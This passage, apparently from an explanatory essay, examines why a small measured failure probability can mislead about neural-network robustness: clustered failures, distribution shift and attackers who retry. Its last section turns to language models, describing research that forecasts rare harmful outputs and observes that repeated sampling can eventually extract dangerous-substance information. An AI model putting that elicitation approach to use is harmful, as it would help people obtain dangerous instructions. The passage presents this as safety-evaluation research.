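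If every pixel may move separately, the certificate becomes very weak. DeformRS certified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 2 pixels, but that radius is the ℓ2 length of the whole displacement field. It therefore covers a uniform shift of all 1,024 pixels by at most a sixteenth of a pixel. A typical deformation of the kind used to measure R_f, with a root-mean-square displacement of one pixel, has a length of 32, far outside the certified radius.

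### How many failures does a small probability allow?

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications have an acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that failures are sufficiently rare. Their example is a network that recognises objects in a car's path. The network will almost certainly never be perfect, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe to use. Zhang and colleagues likewise consider it more realistic to manage a residual risk than to aim for the complete absence of adversarial examples.

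A small failure probability can still mean many failures if a network is used often enough. The expected number of failures is the failure probability multiplied by the number of uses, so a network that fails once per million uses on average would be expected to fail ten times in ten million uses. If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.005%. Ten failures would hardly matter in labelling holiday photographs but would be disastrous in detecting pedestrians.

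After n draws without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one failure is expected, a tester therefore needs about three times as many failure-free draws as there will be uses, or thirty million draws for ten million uses. If the tester made only 3,000 draws and saw no failures, the result would be compatible with nearly 10,000 failures in ten million uses.

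Failures in a widely used network are also unlikely to be independent. Every copy has the same weights, so a weather condition that causes one car's network to fail may do the same to every car in the region on the same morning. The expected number of failures is the same as if they were independent, but many can happen at once, which is worse for a system that needs some copies to keep working while others fail.

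### Errors concentrated on particular inputs

An average failure probability can be low even when a few inputs always fail, like those of classifier B in the first section. Suppose that one image in 100,000 fails under every perturbation and the rest never fail, so the average failure probability is one in 100,000. A tester draws 1,000 images and tries 3,000 perturbations on each. The chance that the 1,000 images include a failing one is about 1%, so the tester will probably see no errors. Treating the three million trials as independent would then give an upper bound of one in a million, ten times below the true rate.

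Three million images with one perturbation each would give about 30 failures. Drawing more perturbations per image cannot make up for too few images when failures cluster on particular images, as they did when Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations and shifts.

When failures are concentrated on certain images, some users also bear more of the risk than others. A security camera records nearly the same background every day. If that background makes the network fail, the failure probability for the camera's owner is close to 100%, however low the average over all customers. A developer can look for such cases by reporting the distribution of failure probabilities over images alongside the average.

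### A test distribution that differs from real use

A failure probability measured under one distribution may be wrong for another. Suppose a network fails on one in a million test inputs, but 0.1% of real inputs are of a kind the test omitted, and the network fails on 5% of those. The omitted inputs add 50 failures per million real inputs, so the overall failure rate is about 51 times the measured one.

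Even a small error in the strength of the noise can change the failure rate several-fold. For a flat boundary and Gaussian noise, a failure rate of one in a million means that the boundary is 4.75 standard deviations from the input. If the real noise is 10% stronger, the boundary is 4.32 standard deviations away, and the rate rises to about eight in a million.

If no perturbation is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the real failure probability is at most c times the measured one. This bound can work well for a single rotation angle, where a tester can include plenty of samples from the whole range. It helps little with pixel noise. If an image has 3,072 values and the noise is 10% stronger in use than in the test, a typical real perturbation is trillions of times as likely in use as in the test, so the bound exceeds 100% unless the measured probability is tiny.

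Webb and colleagues drew the collision network's inputs uniformly from the allowed ranges, but real cars follow lanes and meet at junctions. A violation that is extremely rare under uniform sampling might therefore be fairly common on the road, or might never occur there. The estimates can show which properties are most fragile, but not how often accidents would happen.

A test of an image classifier can miss many failures by leaving out one kind of change, such as brightness. Li and colleagues tested an ordinary ImageNet network whose accuracy was 74.4% on unaltered images and 18.4% when attacks searched for harmful brightness shifts of up to 40%. A typical shift would do less harm than one chosen by an attack. But a car's camera meets large changes in brightness at every tunnel, and a low failure rate under pixel noise would be weak evidence of how the network handles them.

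### Someone who can retry or choose inputs

A failure probability measures how often a network fails when perturbations occur by chance. Someone who can retry without limit will eventually find even a rare failure. If the failure probability is one in a million, the repeated-draw formula gives about a 63% chance of finding at least one failure in a million attempts. With ten attempts, the chance is only one in 100,000, so limiting the number of attempts can be an effective defence against someone who guesses blindly.

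Few attackers would guess blindly, though. Goodfellow's reply to Gilmer and colleagues, that attackers care whether errors are easy to find and repeat, applies here. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer every time it receives the same image, so an attacker has to find an error only once and can then reuse that image with a failure probability of 100%.

A small failure probability is enough evidence when inputs arise by chance, the test distribution resembles real use, and the expected number of failures is tolerable. If someone gains from a failure and can choose the inputs, an attack or a certificate is better evidence than a failure rate.

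### A comparison with language models

Similar gaps appear in language models, where the perturbation is a change of wording. *The Wording Effect* (2026) rephrased benchmark questions without changing their meaning. Phi-4 had a reported score of 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but solved only 38.2% of the problems correctly under every wording tested. As in worst-of-k testing, the second figure can fall but not rise as more wordings are tested.

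Other researchers try to predict rare failures from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each of 100 to 1,000 prompts would produce a given harmful output. They converted the ten highest probabilities to a scale on which extreme values should lie close to a straight line, then extended that line to predict the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts. For instructions on making dangerous substances, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They also found that someone who keeps sampling answers can eventually obtain harmful information, even if no single prompt produces it often.

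These forecasts assume that the small sample contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the same method on real prompts marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Their explanation of how this can happen also applies to images. If one prompt in a hundred million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on the rare ones, no method of extrapolation can predict the failures that the test missed.
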